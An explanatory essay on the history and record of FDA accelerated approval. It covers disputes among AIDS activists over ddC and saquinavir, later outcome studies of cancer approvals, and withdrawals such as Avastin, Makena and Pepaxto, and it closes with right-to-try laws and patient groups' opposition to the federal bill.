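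Epstein shows that both sides of this dispute had respectable scientific arguments, and that the activists added moral and political weight to one side. He complains that early books on the subject treated it as a contest between stodgy officials and activists with the right answer. The activists were also divided. Delaney and others in San Francisco wanted the FDA to approve drugs based on CD4 counts, provided that companies did further studies. The New York activists were warier, and Barr feared that a badly designed scheme would take away their ability to collect data.

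In February 1991 the FDA's advisory committee on antiviral drugs met to consider whether trials could use CD4 counts to measure a drug's benefit. A Harvard statistician had reanalyzed the original AZT trial and found that patients whose counts rose on the drug did better than those whose counts did not, but that the rise explained only part of AZT's benefit. Delaney told the committee that trials lasting two or three years with survival as the endpoint were becoming impossible, because patients would leave as soon as something better came along. Epstein finds this "more than slightly disingenuous", since Project Inform used its meetings and newsletters to encourage patients to follow the latest news and switch treatments. The committee unanimously accepted CD4 counts as a measure for nucleoside analogues, the class of drugs that includes AZT.

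ddI came before the same committee that July. In a trial still under way, patients who stayed on AZT kept losing CD4 cells, while those who switched to ddI had gained about 15 per cubic millimetre of blood after eight weeks. This was a small gain, as a healthy person has many hundreds. The committee recommended approval by five votes to two. Deborah Cotton, a Harvard physician who voted against, expected that patients would now abandon the trial. They did not, and in 1992 the full results showed that switching to ddI was better for patients than staying on AZT. The benefit was modest, and the side effects included nerve damage and, rarely, fatal inflammation of the pancreas.

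The next drug was ddC, made by Hoffmann-La Roche. Roche had refused to offer it through the parallel track until just before the FDA's hearing, so thousands of people were buying it from the underground. The FDA tested these pills and found that some contained no ddC and others contained ten times the recommended dose. The evidence for ddC itself was limited. In the one solid clinical study, according to Harrington, twice as many patients died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. The case for approval rested on small studies in which CD4 counts rose when patients took the two drugs together.

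The committee voted eight to three in April 1992 to recommend ddC in combination with AZT, and the FDA approved it in June under Kessler's new system of accelerated approval. Harrington (2001), in *Ten Texts on Saquinavir*, admits that he voted in favour. He was the community's representative on the committee and had seen nothing to convince him that the drug worked, but most of the activists who debated it the night before the vote wanted it approved. Kessler said that the FDA would withdraw the approval if the later evidence was bad.

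Roche had promised a series of follow-up studies but, according to Harrington, did not do them. Thomas (1994), in *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War*, reported that the company had meanwhile sold tens of millions of dollars' worth of the drug. The publicly funded network did finish ACTG 155, a trial on which the committee had expected final approval to depend. In 1993 it showed no advantage for the combination over AZT alone in patients who had already been taking AZT, but ddC remained on sale.

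Harrington recounts that the Concorde trial that year, which tested AZT early in the course of infection, also cast doubt both on starting AZT early and on the belief that a short-term rise in CD4 cells meant a longer-term benefit. Activists then showed the FDA an analysis by the statistician Tom Fleming of 16 randomised trials of the nucleoside drugs. A rise in CD4 cells went with longer survival in only two of them. Overall, the CD4 count predicted the outcome correctly half the time, no better than chance.

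### The quarrel over saquinavir

Harrington and several colleagues had by now left ACT UP for an offshoot, the Treatment Action Group (TAG). In May 1994 one of them, Gregg Gonsalves, sat on the FDA committee that reviewed d4T, another nucleoside drug from Bristol-Myers. The company had run an exemplary parallel track, which gave 27,000 people one of two doses of d4T and showed that the lower dose was safer. But its confirmatory trial had only 800 patients, which Gonsalves thought too few to show whether the drug was better than AZT. He could not bring himself to vote for approval, but the FDA approved the drug. Harrington writes that the trial's results, 18 months later, proved Gonsalves right.

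Later that month the ACTG released results for Roche's saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors, which attack a different part of the virus. The trial, ACTG 229, had assigned 302 patients to one of three combinations for 24 weeks.

| Result at 24 weeks | AZT, ddC and saquinavir | AZT and saquinavir | AZT and ddC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 95 | 98 | 100 |
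| CD4 count up by 25 cells or 25% | 63% | 53% | 33% |
| Tenfold fall in virus in blood cells | 44% | 9% | 22% |
| Major clinical events | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Deaths | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The triple combination looked best on both laboratory measures. Of the two-drug combinations, the one with saquinavir did better on CD4 counts and the one with ddC did better on the amount of virus. There were too few deaths and illnesses to draw conclusions from, and the researchers warned that they had not designed the trial to detect differences in either.

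By a rough calculation, ACTG 229 was far too small and too short to reliably detect an effect on serious illness or death. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients on existing drugs fall seriously ill or die within a year. A year-long trial would need about 430 patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drug that halves this figure, and about 2,000 in each group if the drug cuts it by only a quarter. ACTG 229 had about 100 in each group and lasted less than half a year.

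TAG learned that Roche meant to seek accelerated approval on these results. On 16 June 1994 eight activists from TAG, Gay Men's Health Crisis, the AIDS Action Council and AIDS Action Baltimore wrote to Kessler, asking him not to invite the application yet. They argued that patients faced a "deadly double bind" when nobody had measured what a drug did. Patients might give up years of life by refusing it or risk their health for nothing by taking it. The activists added that approval would make saquinavir the standard against which researchers had to test every later protease inhibitor, although nobody knew whether it helped. They reminded Kessler of the ddC studies and said that Roche's planned follow-up trials of saquinavir, with 1,200 and 1,800 patients, were too weak to measure its effect.

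They proposed a large, simple trial instead of approval. Almost anyone with HIV and a CD4 count below 500 could join and keep taking any of the older drugs. Participants would receive one of two doses of saquinavir or a placebo. People who had run out of treatments, or whose count had fallen below 50, would have a separate programme. If the three groups were the same size, two in three participants would get the drug. That would have been much more access than an ordinary trial gives, but chance would still have decided who got the drug.

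At a meeting with Kessler on 11 July, the activists pointed out a gap in accelerated approval. An FDA official said Bristol-Myers had promised to withdraw d4T if its trial failed to show a benefit. The activists asked what would happen if the trial was inconclusive, which they thought more likely. They suggested that the FDA review a company's trial plans in public before the main trials began, and fine companies that broke their promises. Kessler doubted he had the power to impose fines.

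Roche got hold of the letter and, according to Harrington, faxed it to scores of activist organisations. In August the financial weekly Barron's ran a long article on the dispute and asked in its headline whether there were too many drugs for AIDS. An unsigned circular at an ACT UP meeting in New York called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite". More than 50 organisations joined a campaign to defend accelerated approval, according to POZ's *Protease Inhibited*.

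They had a better argument than the one in the circular. Delaney told Thomas that the FDA should approve protease inhibitors as fast as possible, even if that meant never really knowing how well they worked. This was a reasonable view for someone with very few CD4 cells left, who would probably die before TAG's question was answered. Jeff Getty of ACT UP's San Francisco chapter had expected to have a protease inhibitor by November.

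In his history, Harrington describes these opponents as "intoxicated with access". He claims that most people with HIV had no such access, and that many did not want toxic, expensive drugs without clear evidence of benefit. He offers no survey to support this, and his own side was in a minority. TAG was in part trying to repair a system that its members had helped to build. Epstein's account of the earlier years shows that the New York activists had themselves promoted CD4 counts and supported ddI's approval based on them. In 1991 Barr had said that they might find a year later that they had made a mistake, but that the alternative was no treatment.

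The FDA's advisory committee took up the dispute on 12 and 13 September. Activists denounced TAG for two days. TAG explained that it supported both expanded access and accelerated approval, provided that a trial likely to show whether the drug prolonged health or life was well under way by the time of approval. This eased the dispute somewhat, and the factions then worked together to press the three companies developing protease inhibitors, Roche, Merck and Abbott, to offer the drugs to people with advanced AIDS. The resulting programmes were small, with about a thousand patients each.

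Accounts differ on how much Roche conceded. Harrington writes that it doubled one of its trials from 1,500 patients to 3,000 in response to TAG. POZ reports that it rejected the large trial. Both can be true if Roche refused TAG's design but enlarged a study of its own, though Harrington's starting figure of 1,500 matches neither of the trials Roche had planned in May. Roche applied for approval of saquinavir in August 1995. By then TAG also supported approval, and the FDA granted it that December.

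TAG had more success with Abbott, which tested its drug, ritonavir, much as the activists had proposed. Patients with advanced AIDS received ritonavir or a placebo on top of whatever older drugs they chose. In February 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months, and the FDA gave it full approval almost at once. Delaney had been wrong that patients would no longer stay in a trial that counted deaths, though he had been warning about trials lasting years. A trial could show within months that a drug as strong as ritonavir worked, whereas the weak nucleoside drugs needed long trials because their benefit was so small. Getting this evidence still meant that people in the placebo group died who would probably have lived longer on ritonavir.

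### Whether TAG was right

Harrington claimed in 2001 that TAG had helped to prevent saquinavir's approval in mid-1994, and that this was fortunate because thousands of people would otherwise have taken a weak drug at too low a dose. Their virus would have become resistant to it and perhaps to the stronger protease inhibitors that arrived in early 1996.

It is hard to know how much of the delay TAG caused. Roche's director of virology told POZ that the FDA required data on 500 patients who had taken saquinavir for six months. In June 1994 the company had fewer than 200 from ACTG 229. Unless the FDA set that requirement because of TAG's letter, Roche would have had to wait anyway.

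The delay wasn't good for everyone, either. In May 1996 Roche reported that saquinavir, taken with an older drug, prolonged survival in people with advanced disease. Some of those who died in 1994 and 1995 would therefore probably have lived longer with it, and resistance to drugs that did not yet exist would have harmed them only if they had survived into 1996. Harrington's argument is much better for people who were well enough to survive until the stronger drugs came. In the summer of 1994 nobody knew when that would be, so neither side could say how many patients were in each group.

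Harrington conceded one mistake, that TAG had not consulted other activists before sending the letter. He thought more of them would have understood its aims if it had.

### The argument over the legacy

Patient groups for other diseases have since modeled themselves on ACT UP. Gonsalves, who signed the 1994 letter, objected to this in a 2023 article in The Nation, *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*. He thinks these groups remember the slogan "drugs into bodies" but forget that the activists went on to demand "access AND answers". He blames desperation in some cases and collusion with drug companies in others.

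He argues mainly that the FDA has little left to bargain with once it approves a drug early, as Roche showed with ddC, because approval is the only reward it can offer a company for finishing its trials. He criticizes the Promising Pathways Act, a bill that would let companies sell a drug without even the surrogate evidence that accelerated approval requires and give them up to eight years to supply better data. He also argues against leaving the judgement to patients and their doctors, noting that when the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved before 1962, it found a third of them ineffective. He would bring back the parallel track, under which companies would give drugs to thousands of patients before approval while the trials continue.

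The groups Gonsalves criticises are quoting ACT UP correctly. In 1988 it demanded access to drugs straight after phase 1 and wanted the FDA to declare placebo trials unethical, a rule that would have prevented the ritonavir trial. Many AIDS activists, including Delaney, were still putting speed first in 1994. Gonsalves speaks for the faction that changed its mind. The history of ddC gives him good reason to think that faction was right to change, but the other has as much claim to the legacy of AIDS activism.

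His remedy may also be too expensive for small companies. The parallel track worked for ddI because Bristol-Myers could afford to make the drug and give it away. Levi thought a smaller company would not have had the resources, and John James, who edited the newsletter AIDS Treatment News, said at the time that expanded access worked only with a "public-spirited and well-financed" company. Gonsalves accuses companies that plead poverty of holding patients hostage. That may be a fair charge against a large manufacturer, but a small firm with one drug and no sales may be unable to afford a free supply, and its patients would need somebody else to pay for it.

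## What accelerated approval delivers and where it fails

In 1996, looking back on the fights over ddC and saquinavir, Harrington thought the FDA could never remove a drug it had approved early unless the drug caused "truly ghoulish side effects". He also expected companies to lose interest in their promised trials once they could sell the drug. The FDA has since used accelerated approval more than 300 times, according to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*. Dozens of these approvals have ended in withdrawal, so Harrington was too pessimistic about removal, but he was largely right about the trials.

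### The 1992 rule step by step

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a drug qualifies for accelerated approval if it treats a serious or life-threatening illness and offers patients a meaningful benefit over existing treatments, for example by helping people for whom those treatments haven't worked.

The company must then show, in adequate and well-controlled trials, that the drug changes a surrogate endpoint. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* reproduces a legal definition that separates two kinds. Some surrogates, such as blood pressure, are "known to predict" a benefit to patients, and a company can use them to win ordinary approval. For accelerated approval, a surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Officials judge this from what scientists know about the disease and its treatment, but the rule sets no minimum probability,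 so one official could accept 55 per cent and another require 80, and both would be following the rule. Sasinowski and Varond (2016), in *FDA's Flexibility in Subpart H Approvals*, examined 19 approvals for diseases other than AIDS and cancer to determine what the agency had accepted in practice.

*Approval based on a surrogate endpoint*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, says that confirmatory trials would "usually be studies already underway" and that the company must carry them out "with due diligence", but it gives no deadline.

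If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. The 1992 rule allowed the FDA to withdraw approval, after offering the company a hearing, if the trial failed or the company did not pursue it diligently. The rule did not require withdrawal, and an approval could remain unresolved for years. Each approval covers one indication, or particular use of the drug, so a drug can lose one indication and stay on sale for others.

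### How a measurement can improve while patients do not

Most accelerated approvals are now for cancer drugs. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers the 133 cancer approvals between 1992 and 2022 that had since been converted to regular approval or withdrawn. For 112 of them, the main measure was the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. For 90, the main trial had no comparison group because every patient received the drug. Such a trial can show that a drug attacks tumours, since they seldom shrink by themselves, but it cannot show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

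Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people take a cancer drug. Tumours shrink in 35 of them, who live four months longer, a total gain of 140 months. The other 65 get only the side effects, which shorten their lives by two months each, a total loss of 130 months. The average patient gains only three days, even though the response rate is a respectable 35 per cent. If the side effects shortened their lives by three months instead of two, the drug would do more harm than good. Tumours may also grow back quickly from the cells that resisted the drug, so even the patients who respond may gain little.

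Early trials can also miss dangers. The typical trial in the study by Tibau and colleagues had 130 patients. A side effect that kills one patient in 200 has about an even chance of killing nobody in a trial of that size. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, mostly by adding warnings to the label, and two left the market for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group of drugs with ordinary approval, so it cannot show how many of these problems a longer trial would have caught.

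### Why trials slow down once a drug is on sale

A hypothetical drug would earn $200 million a year and has an even chance of failing its final trial. Without early approval, the company earns nothing until the trial results are in, so each year of delay costs it an expected $100 million. With early approval, the company sells the drug during the trial and would lose those sales if the trial failed, so each year of delay gains it an expected $100 million.

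If the chance of failure were only 10 per cent, a year's delay would be worth $20 million to the company, which might well prefer a quick result that would persuade doctors and insurers. Companies therefore have the most reason to stall on the drugs that are least likely to work. Consistent with this, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* that cancer drugs that turned out to lengthen life took a median of 2.2 years to win regular approval, while the others took 3.7. But a large benefit also shows up sooner in a trial, so the gap does not prove that any company stalled.

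Because patients who can already get the drug are hard to recruit, even a diligent company may run the confirmatory trial in a different group, often people at an earlier stage of the disease. The trial may then succeed without showing whether the drug helps the patients it was first approved for.

Insurers could restore some of the incentive by paying less for drugs whose benefits are unconfirmed. In 2023 the US government announced that Medicare, its health insurance for people aged 65 and over, would do this, but *Clinical and Economic Burden of Diseases with Accelerated Approval Therapies* reports that the plan never took effect.

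### How many approvals hold up

The best-known count comes from *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, JAMA, 2024). It covers the 46 cancer indications that the FDA granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, a period chosen so that each company had had more than five years to finish its trial. The trials showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life for 20 of the indications, and showed neither for 19. The other seven still had no result.

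The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine conversions lacked evidence of either benefit. Liu and colleagues also examined all 48 conversions among cancer drugs approved early from 2013 to 2023. The FDA based 19 on longer survival, 21 on slower tumour growth and seven on tumour shrinkage, the kind of evidence that had justified early approval. The remaining conversion followed a negative trial. In 30 of the 48 cases, the regular approval covered a different use from the original one. In *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), Cliff told the cancer-research association AACR that the FDA gives up "significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because it is then harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

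Over a longer period, Tibau and colleagues counted 167 early approvals for cancer between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61 per cent) to regular approval, 31 (19 per cent) had ended in withdrawal, and 34 (20 per cent) remained open. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years. Of the 31 withdrawals, 24 came in the last five years of the count.

Accelerated approval has worked better for some diseases than for cancer, and worse for others. *Expediting treatments in the 21st century* (Domike, Raju and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly approvals were converted or withdrawn.

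| Disease group | Early approvals before 2021 | Settled within 3 years | Settled within 5 years | Settled by end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 29 | 59% | 93% | 100% |
| Cancer | 164 | 32% | 61% | 66% |
| All others | 60 | 9% | 31% | 64% |

Of the 194 approvals settled by the end of 2022, 159 were converted to full approval and 35 were withdrawn. HIV leads partly because it has a better surrogate, the amount of virus in the blood. The FDA came to trust this measure in the late 1990s, and after that a company could confirm an HIV drug's benefit by showing that it kept the virus down for about a year. Outside cancer and HIV, companies usually have to establish a new surrogate for each disease, and when a disease progresses slowly, it takes a long time to find out whether a drug has helped.

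### What patients gained from the early years

Defenders of accelerated approval start with HIV. BIO (2022), the biotechnology industry's trade association, credits surrogate endpoints with getting HIV drugs to patients in time to save lives. For example, the FDA approved Merck's indinavir early in 1996 on laboratory measures, and a large trial published the following year found that adding it to older drugs roughly halved the risk of AIDS or death. There have been successes in cancer too, such as imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Tibau and colleagues put the typical head start over ordinary approval at about three years, which is often longer than someone with an advanced cancer has to live.

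Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated how many years of life Medicare patients gained from early access. They used insurance records to estimate how many patients took each of 90 cancer treatments between early approval and either conversion, withdrawal or the end of 2020, then applied the survival results from each drug's trials to those patients. About 179,000 people had early access, and together they gained some 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of about five months each.

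The drugs' benefits varied widely around the average. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of the gain. Nearly half of the 90 approvals produced none, and four appeared to shorten lives. The 31,000 people who took breast cancer drugs gained about 1,650 years of life in total, an average of 19 days each. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, of which $11.9 billion went on uses with no survival benefit.

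One reason for the poor results is that drugs that lengthen life tend to leave the scheme sooner than those that don't. Among the breast cancer approvals, a decision took 16 months on average for drugs with a survival benefit and 36 months for those without one. More patients therefore took the drugs that did not lengthen life.

Naci and colleagues assumed that, without accelerated approval, each drug would have become available on the date when the FDA eventually converted it to regular approval. A company that could not sell its drug would probably have finished the trial sooner, so the true gain from early access is probably smaller than they estimated. Their estimate could also be too low, because they counted drugs without survival data as adding no life and left out improvements in quality of life.

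Longer survival is also hard to show in cancer trials, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens. Tibau and colleagues scored 98 confirmatory trials on a European scale that also includes side effects and quality of life, and rated the benefit as high in 46 of them. That is about 47% of the trials, whereas only a third of converted drugs lengthened survival.

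*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) went further and argued that trials may not be the only way to confirm a benefit. It found that most of the early-approved drugs it studied did better in ordinary practice than existing treatments. But doctors choose who gets a new drug, and they may have chosen patients who were likely to live longer anyway. Three of the four authors work for Genentech, which makes several of these drugs.

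By Montazerhodjat and Lo's reasoning about lethal diseases, a scheme that never approved a useless drug would be too cautious. On that view, a withdrawal rate of one in five is acceptable in return for drugs like indinavir and imatinib. The critics have a stronger case against conversions to regular approval, because a drug converted on weak evidence may never face another trial.

### Avastin, Makena and aducanumab

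Genentech, the maker of Avastin, was the first company to fight the withdrawal of a drug's approval until the FDA revoked it. In the trial behind Avastin's 2008 approval for advanced breast cancer, women who took it went more than eleven months before their tumours grew, compared with about six months for those who did not. In the follow-up trials the gain was between one and three months, and women who took the drug did not live longer. It could also cause life-threatening bleeding and holes in the bowel. FDA advisers voted 12 to 1 in July 2010 to withdraw the breast cancer approval, but Genentech demanded a hearing, and the agency did not revoke the approval until November 2011.

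Patient groups were divided. Susan G. Komen for the Cure, the largest US breast cancer charity, and the Ovarian Cancer National Alliance asked the FDA to keep the approval. The National Breast Cancer Coalition and Breast Cancer Action supported withdrawing it. At the hearing, women with advanced cancer said that Avastin was keeping them alive. Some of them may have been right, since a few patients can do much better than the average. But any women the drug had killed could not testify, and no test could identify the women it would help.

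Makena, a hormone injection, took longer to remove. The FDA approved it in 2011 for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In the original trial, 37 per cent of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, against 55 per cent on placebo. The agency treated fewer early births as a surrogate for healthier babies. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, the drug neither prevented early births nor made newborns healthier. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, held a hearing in 2022 and withdrew approval in April 2023.

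A coalition led by the National Consumers League wanted to keep Makena on sale, and the National Women's Health Network wanted it withdrawn. The drug's supporters pointed out that most women in the second trial lived in Russia and Ukraine and had a lower risk of premature birth than many Americans, especially Black women. That criticism was fair, but early approval had helped cause the problem, because American women could get Makena from their doctors and few would join a trial that might give them a placebo. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* uses Avastin and Makena as examples of how patients can spend years exposed to the risks of drugs that do not help them.

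The main dispute over aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, came before approval. Biogen stopped both of its large trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. When the remaining data came in, one trial suggested that a high dose slowed mental decline by 22 per cent and the other showed no benefit. In November 2020 none of the FDA's 11 advisers accepted the positive trial as sufficient evidence that the drug worked. The agency approved it anyway in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Three advisers resigned. Brain scans had shown swelling or small bleeds in about 40 per cent of patients on the high dose, mostly without serious symptoms.

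The Alzheimer's Association, the largest US charity for the disease, had campaigned for aducanumab's approval. The best-known opponent of approval was Public Citizen, a consumer group with no particular tie to people with Alzheimer's. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to confirm the benefit, but Medicare refused in 2022 to pay for the drug outside trials, and few patients took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, so nobody will learn whether it worked. Another amyloid drug, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a large trial, and the FDA gave it regular approval in 2023. Relying on the surrogate may therefore have been reasonable, even though the evidence for aducanumab itself was poor.

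### What Congress changed in 2022

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, passed in December 2022, lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on progress every six months, and they now break the law if they fail to pursue the trial diligently. In guidance described by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the FDA also tells companies to state on the label that the benefit is uncertain.

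The act also made withdrawal quicker. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* lists four grounds for it: the company has not pursued its study diligently, the study has failed to confirm the benefit, other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or the company has promoted the drug misleadingly. These resemble the grounds in the 1992 rule. The main change is that a company can no longer insist on a hearing like Genentech's. Instead, it gets a written explanation, a chance to reply, and a meeting with the FDA's commissioner or a deputy. The public can also comment.

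The agency first completed this procedure in February 2024, when it withdrew approval of Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. In the confirmatory trial, patients who took Pepaxto lived a median of about 20 months, compared with 25 months for those who took the comparison drug. The withdrawal came seven months after the FDA proposed it, much faster than with Makena, though Pepaxto's maker had already stopped selling the drug in the United States.

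In September 2026, people with small cell lung cancer that had worsened after chemotherapy were left waiting for one possible treatment and lost another. Choudhury, in *Merck, Daiichi pull US application for second partnered cancer therapy*, reported that the companies withdrew their request for accelerated approval after the FDA found the results of a mid-stage study inadequate. They had nearly finished recruiting for a larger trial and will wait for its results. Five days later, the FDA withdrew its 2020 approval of Zepzelca for this use because the confirmatory trial had failed to show that patients lived longer (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

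The European Union has had a similar scheme, conditional marketing authorisation, since 2006. It covers drugs for serious diseases with no satisfactory treatment, if the benefit of having the drug now outweighs the risk of incomplete evidence. The main difference is that companies must apply to renew a conditional authorisation every year, whereas an accelerated approval in the United States continues until somebody ends it. Annual renewal has not obviously produced tougher decisions, however. When the European Medicines Agency reviewed the scheme's first ten years, it counted 30 authorisations. Regulators had revoked none of them, 11 had become standard, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons.

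### Promises to gather evidence later

Domike and colleagues found that 98 per cent of the accelerated approvals granted up to 2010 had been converted to regular approval or withdrawn by the end of 2022. But the evidence can take years to arrive. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes a study of four cancer approvals that ended in withdrawal, in which the first bad results appeared between one year and more than nine years after approval. In nine of the 31 cancer withdrawals that Tibau and colleagues counted, the stated reason was that no confirmatory data existed, even though patients had taken the drugs for years.

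Setting deadlines has not ensured that companies confirm a drug's benefit on time. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, examined US cancer approvals based on trials without a comparison group. By August 2025, 67 were still unconfirmed, and 18 of those were past their deadline. Delays extend beyond accelerated approval. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that hundreds of the studies the FDA had ordered on drugs and medical devices already on sale were late.

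Companies have completed confirmatory trials fastest when the trials were already under way at the time of early approval. Tibau and colleagues found that cancer drugs whose trials had begun by then reached regular approval after a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the rest. Among drugs that were withdrawn, the figures were 3.8 and 7.3 years. Some of this difference must come from the companies themselves, since those that trust their drug and have money to spend tend to start early. But when a trial enrolls its patients before the drug goes on sale, far fewer of them leave to get the drug by prescription, and the company has less scope to delay the result. In September 1994, TAG asked the FDA to require this early start, and Congress gave the agency clear power to do so 28 years later.

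## Right-to-try laws: what they permit and who uses them

Under accelerated approval, the FDA decides which drugs with unconfirmed benefits patients can take. Right-to-try laws let a patient ask a manufacturer for an unapproved drug without needing the agency's permission. Before any legislature passed such a law, a patient group tried to win the same freedom in court.

### The Abigail Alliance case

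Abigail Burroughs died of head and neck cancer in 2001, aged 21. Her doctors thought cetuximab (Erbitux), then in trials for other cancers, might help her. She did not qualify for the trials, and the manufacturer would not supply the drug outside them. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which sued the FDA in 2003. The agency approved cetuximab for head and neck cancer in 2006.

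The Alliance relied on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take away life or liberty without due process of law. US courts read this as protecting certain fundamental rights, which the government may restrict only for a compelling reason and no more than necessary. Restrictions on other rights need only be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, a test the government nearly always passes. The Alliance argued that terminally ill patients with no approved options had a fundamental right to buy drugs that had passed phase 1 trials. It said the FDA had no good reason to keep a drug from dying patients if the drug was safe enough to test on hundreds of volunteers.

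A district court rejected the claim in 2004. In May 2006 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Alliance, but the full court reversed that ruling 8–2 in August 2007. According to FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007), the majority found no such right "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition".

The outcome depended on how the judges described the right. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority saw a narrow claim to drugs that nobody had yet shown to be safe, while the dissenters saw "a right to save one's life". The majority's description omits that the patient will die without the drug, and the dissenters' is accurate only if the drug works, which most experimental drugs do not. Having rejected the fundamental right, the majority asked only whether the restriction was rational. Judge Thomas Griffith, in an opinion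 quoted by InsureReinsure, found it rational to protect even terminally ill patients from potentially unsafe drugs. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008.

Winning the lawsuit would not have solved Abigail Burroughs's problem, because a right against the government does not oblige a company to supply its drug.

### From Colorado to Congress

The majority had said that elected politicians were better placed than judges to strike the balance. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank in Arizona, took the cause to them. It drafted a model bill, and in May 2014 Colorado became the first state to enact it. Montana became the thirteenth in 2015. The institute takes credit for 41 state laws, according to FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026).

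The state laws had little legal force, because federal law still prohibited companies from shipping unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission, and states cannot waive that prohibition. The laws did create political pressure, however. When the FDA announced a shorter application form for expanded access, the Goldwater Institute's president, Darcy Olsen, called it "lipstick on a pig" and said compassionate use should be the rule for everyone.

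The federal bill had the names of four patients in its title. The Senate passed it without opposition in 2017, the House passed it by 250 votes to 169 in May 2018, and President Trump signed it on 30 May.

### What a request involves

Under both right to try and expanded access, a doctor first concludes that approved treatments have failed or will not help, and that the patient cannot join a trial. The doctor then asks the manufacturer for the drug, and the request ends if the manufacturer refuses.

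If the manufacturer agrees to supply the drug under right to try, treatment can begin once the doctor certifies that the patient is eligible and the patient gives written consent. The drug must have completed phase 1 and still be in development. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, the FDA must also not have approved it for any use or placed it on clinical hold.

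For expanded access, the doctor also sends the FDA a form that takes about 45 minutes to fill out. FDA reviewers check whether the possible benefit justifies the risk and whether supplying the drug would interfere with trials. An ethics committee, or one of its members, must agree too. Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, testified in 2016 that the agency usually granted emergency requests over the phone and decided the others in a median of four days.

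| | Federal right to try | Expanded access for one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Life-threatening | Serious or life-threatening |
| Who must agree | Patient, doctor, company | Patient, doctor, company, FDA, ethics committee |
| Reports to the FDA | Yearly summary from the company | Serious side effects as they occur, and a summary of the results |
| Liability | Company and doctor protected except for gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate harm | Ordinary state law |
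| Must the company supply the drug? | No | No |
| Must an insurer pay? | No | No |

The company may charge the patient its direct costs under either system. The patient may also have to pay for the clinic's time and for treating any side effects.

The Act also bars the FDA from counting a right-to-try patient's outcome against a drug when the agency later decides whether to approve it, unless the outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety. Congress included this clause because companies feared that a death outside a trial would damage their application.

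### Patient groups against the bill

In 2018, dozens of patient organisations signed letters to congressional leaders opposing the federal bill, although it was meant to help many of their members. The signatories included the National Organization for Rare Disorders, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, the Leukemia & Lymphoma Society, the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm and Friends of Cancer Research.

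They objected that the bill removed the safeguard of FDA review but still let companies refuse requests. The FDA was already granting nearly every request, and it was companies that were turning patients away. Patients who bypassed the FDA would also lose its reviewers' advice. Reviewers can see confidential results from other trials of the same drug, and the FDA's commissioner told Congress in 2017 that they asked for changes, for example to the dose or the monitoring, in about one case in ten.

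The American Society of Clinical Oncology, which represents cancer doctors, opposed right-to-try laws for similar reasons. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson also said they supported FDA oversight when they gave experimental drugs to patients outside trials.

Patients also campaigned for the bill, including the four named in its title, and the organisations that signed the letters could not claim to speak for them. But the letters are direct evidence that patient groups do not support every measure politicians propose in patients' name. Although these groups had often asked the FDA to move faster, they opposed this bill, which promised speed, because they thought it would make access more dangerous without making it more likely.

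### How many people have used the law

In November 2018, a patient with an aggressive brain cancer became the first to receive a drug under the Act, at the University of California, Irvine, according to Endpoints News' *The first patient has been treated under the controversial 'right to try'*. After a year, RAPS knew of only two patients who had publicly said they had used the Act.

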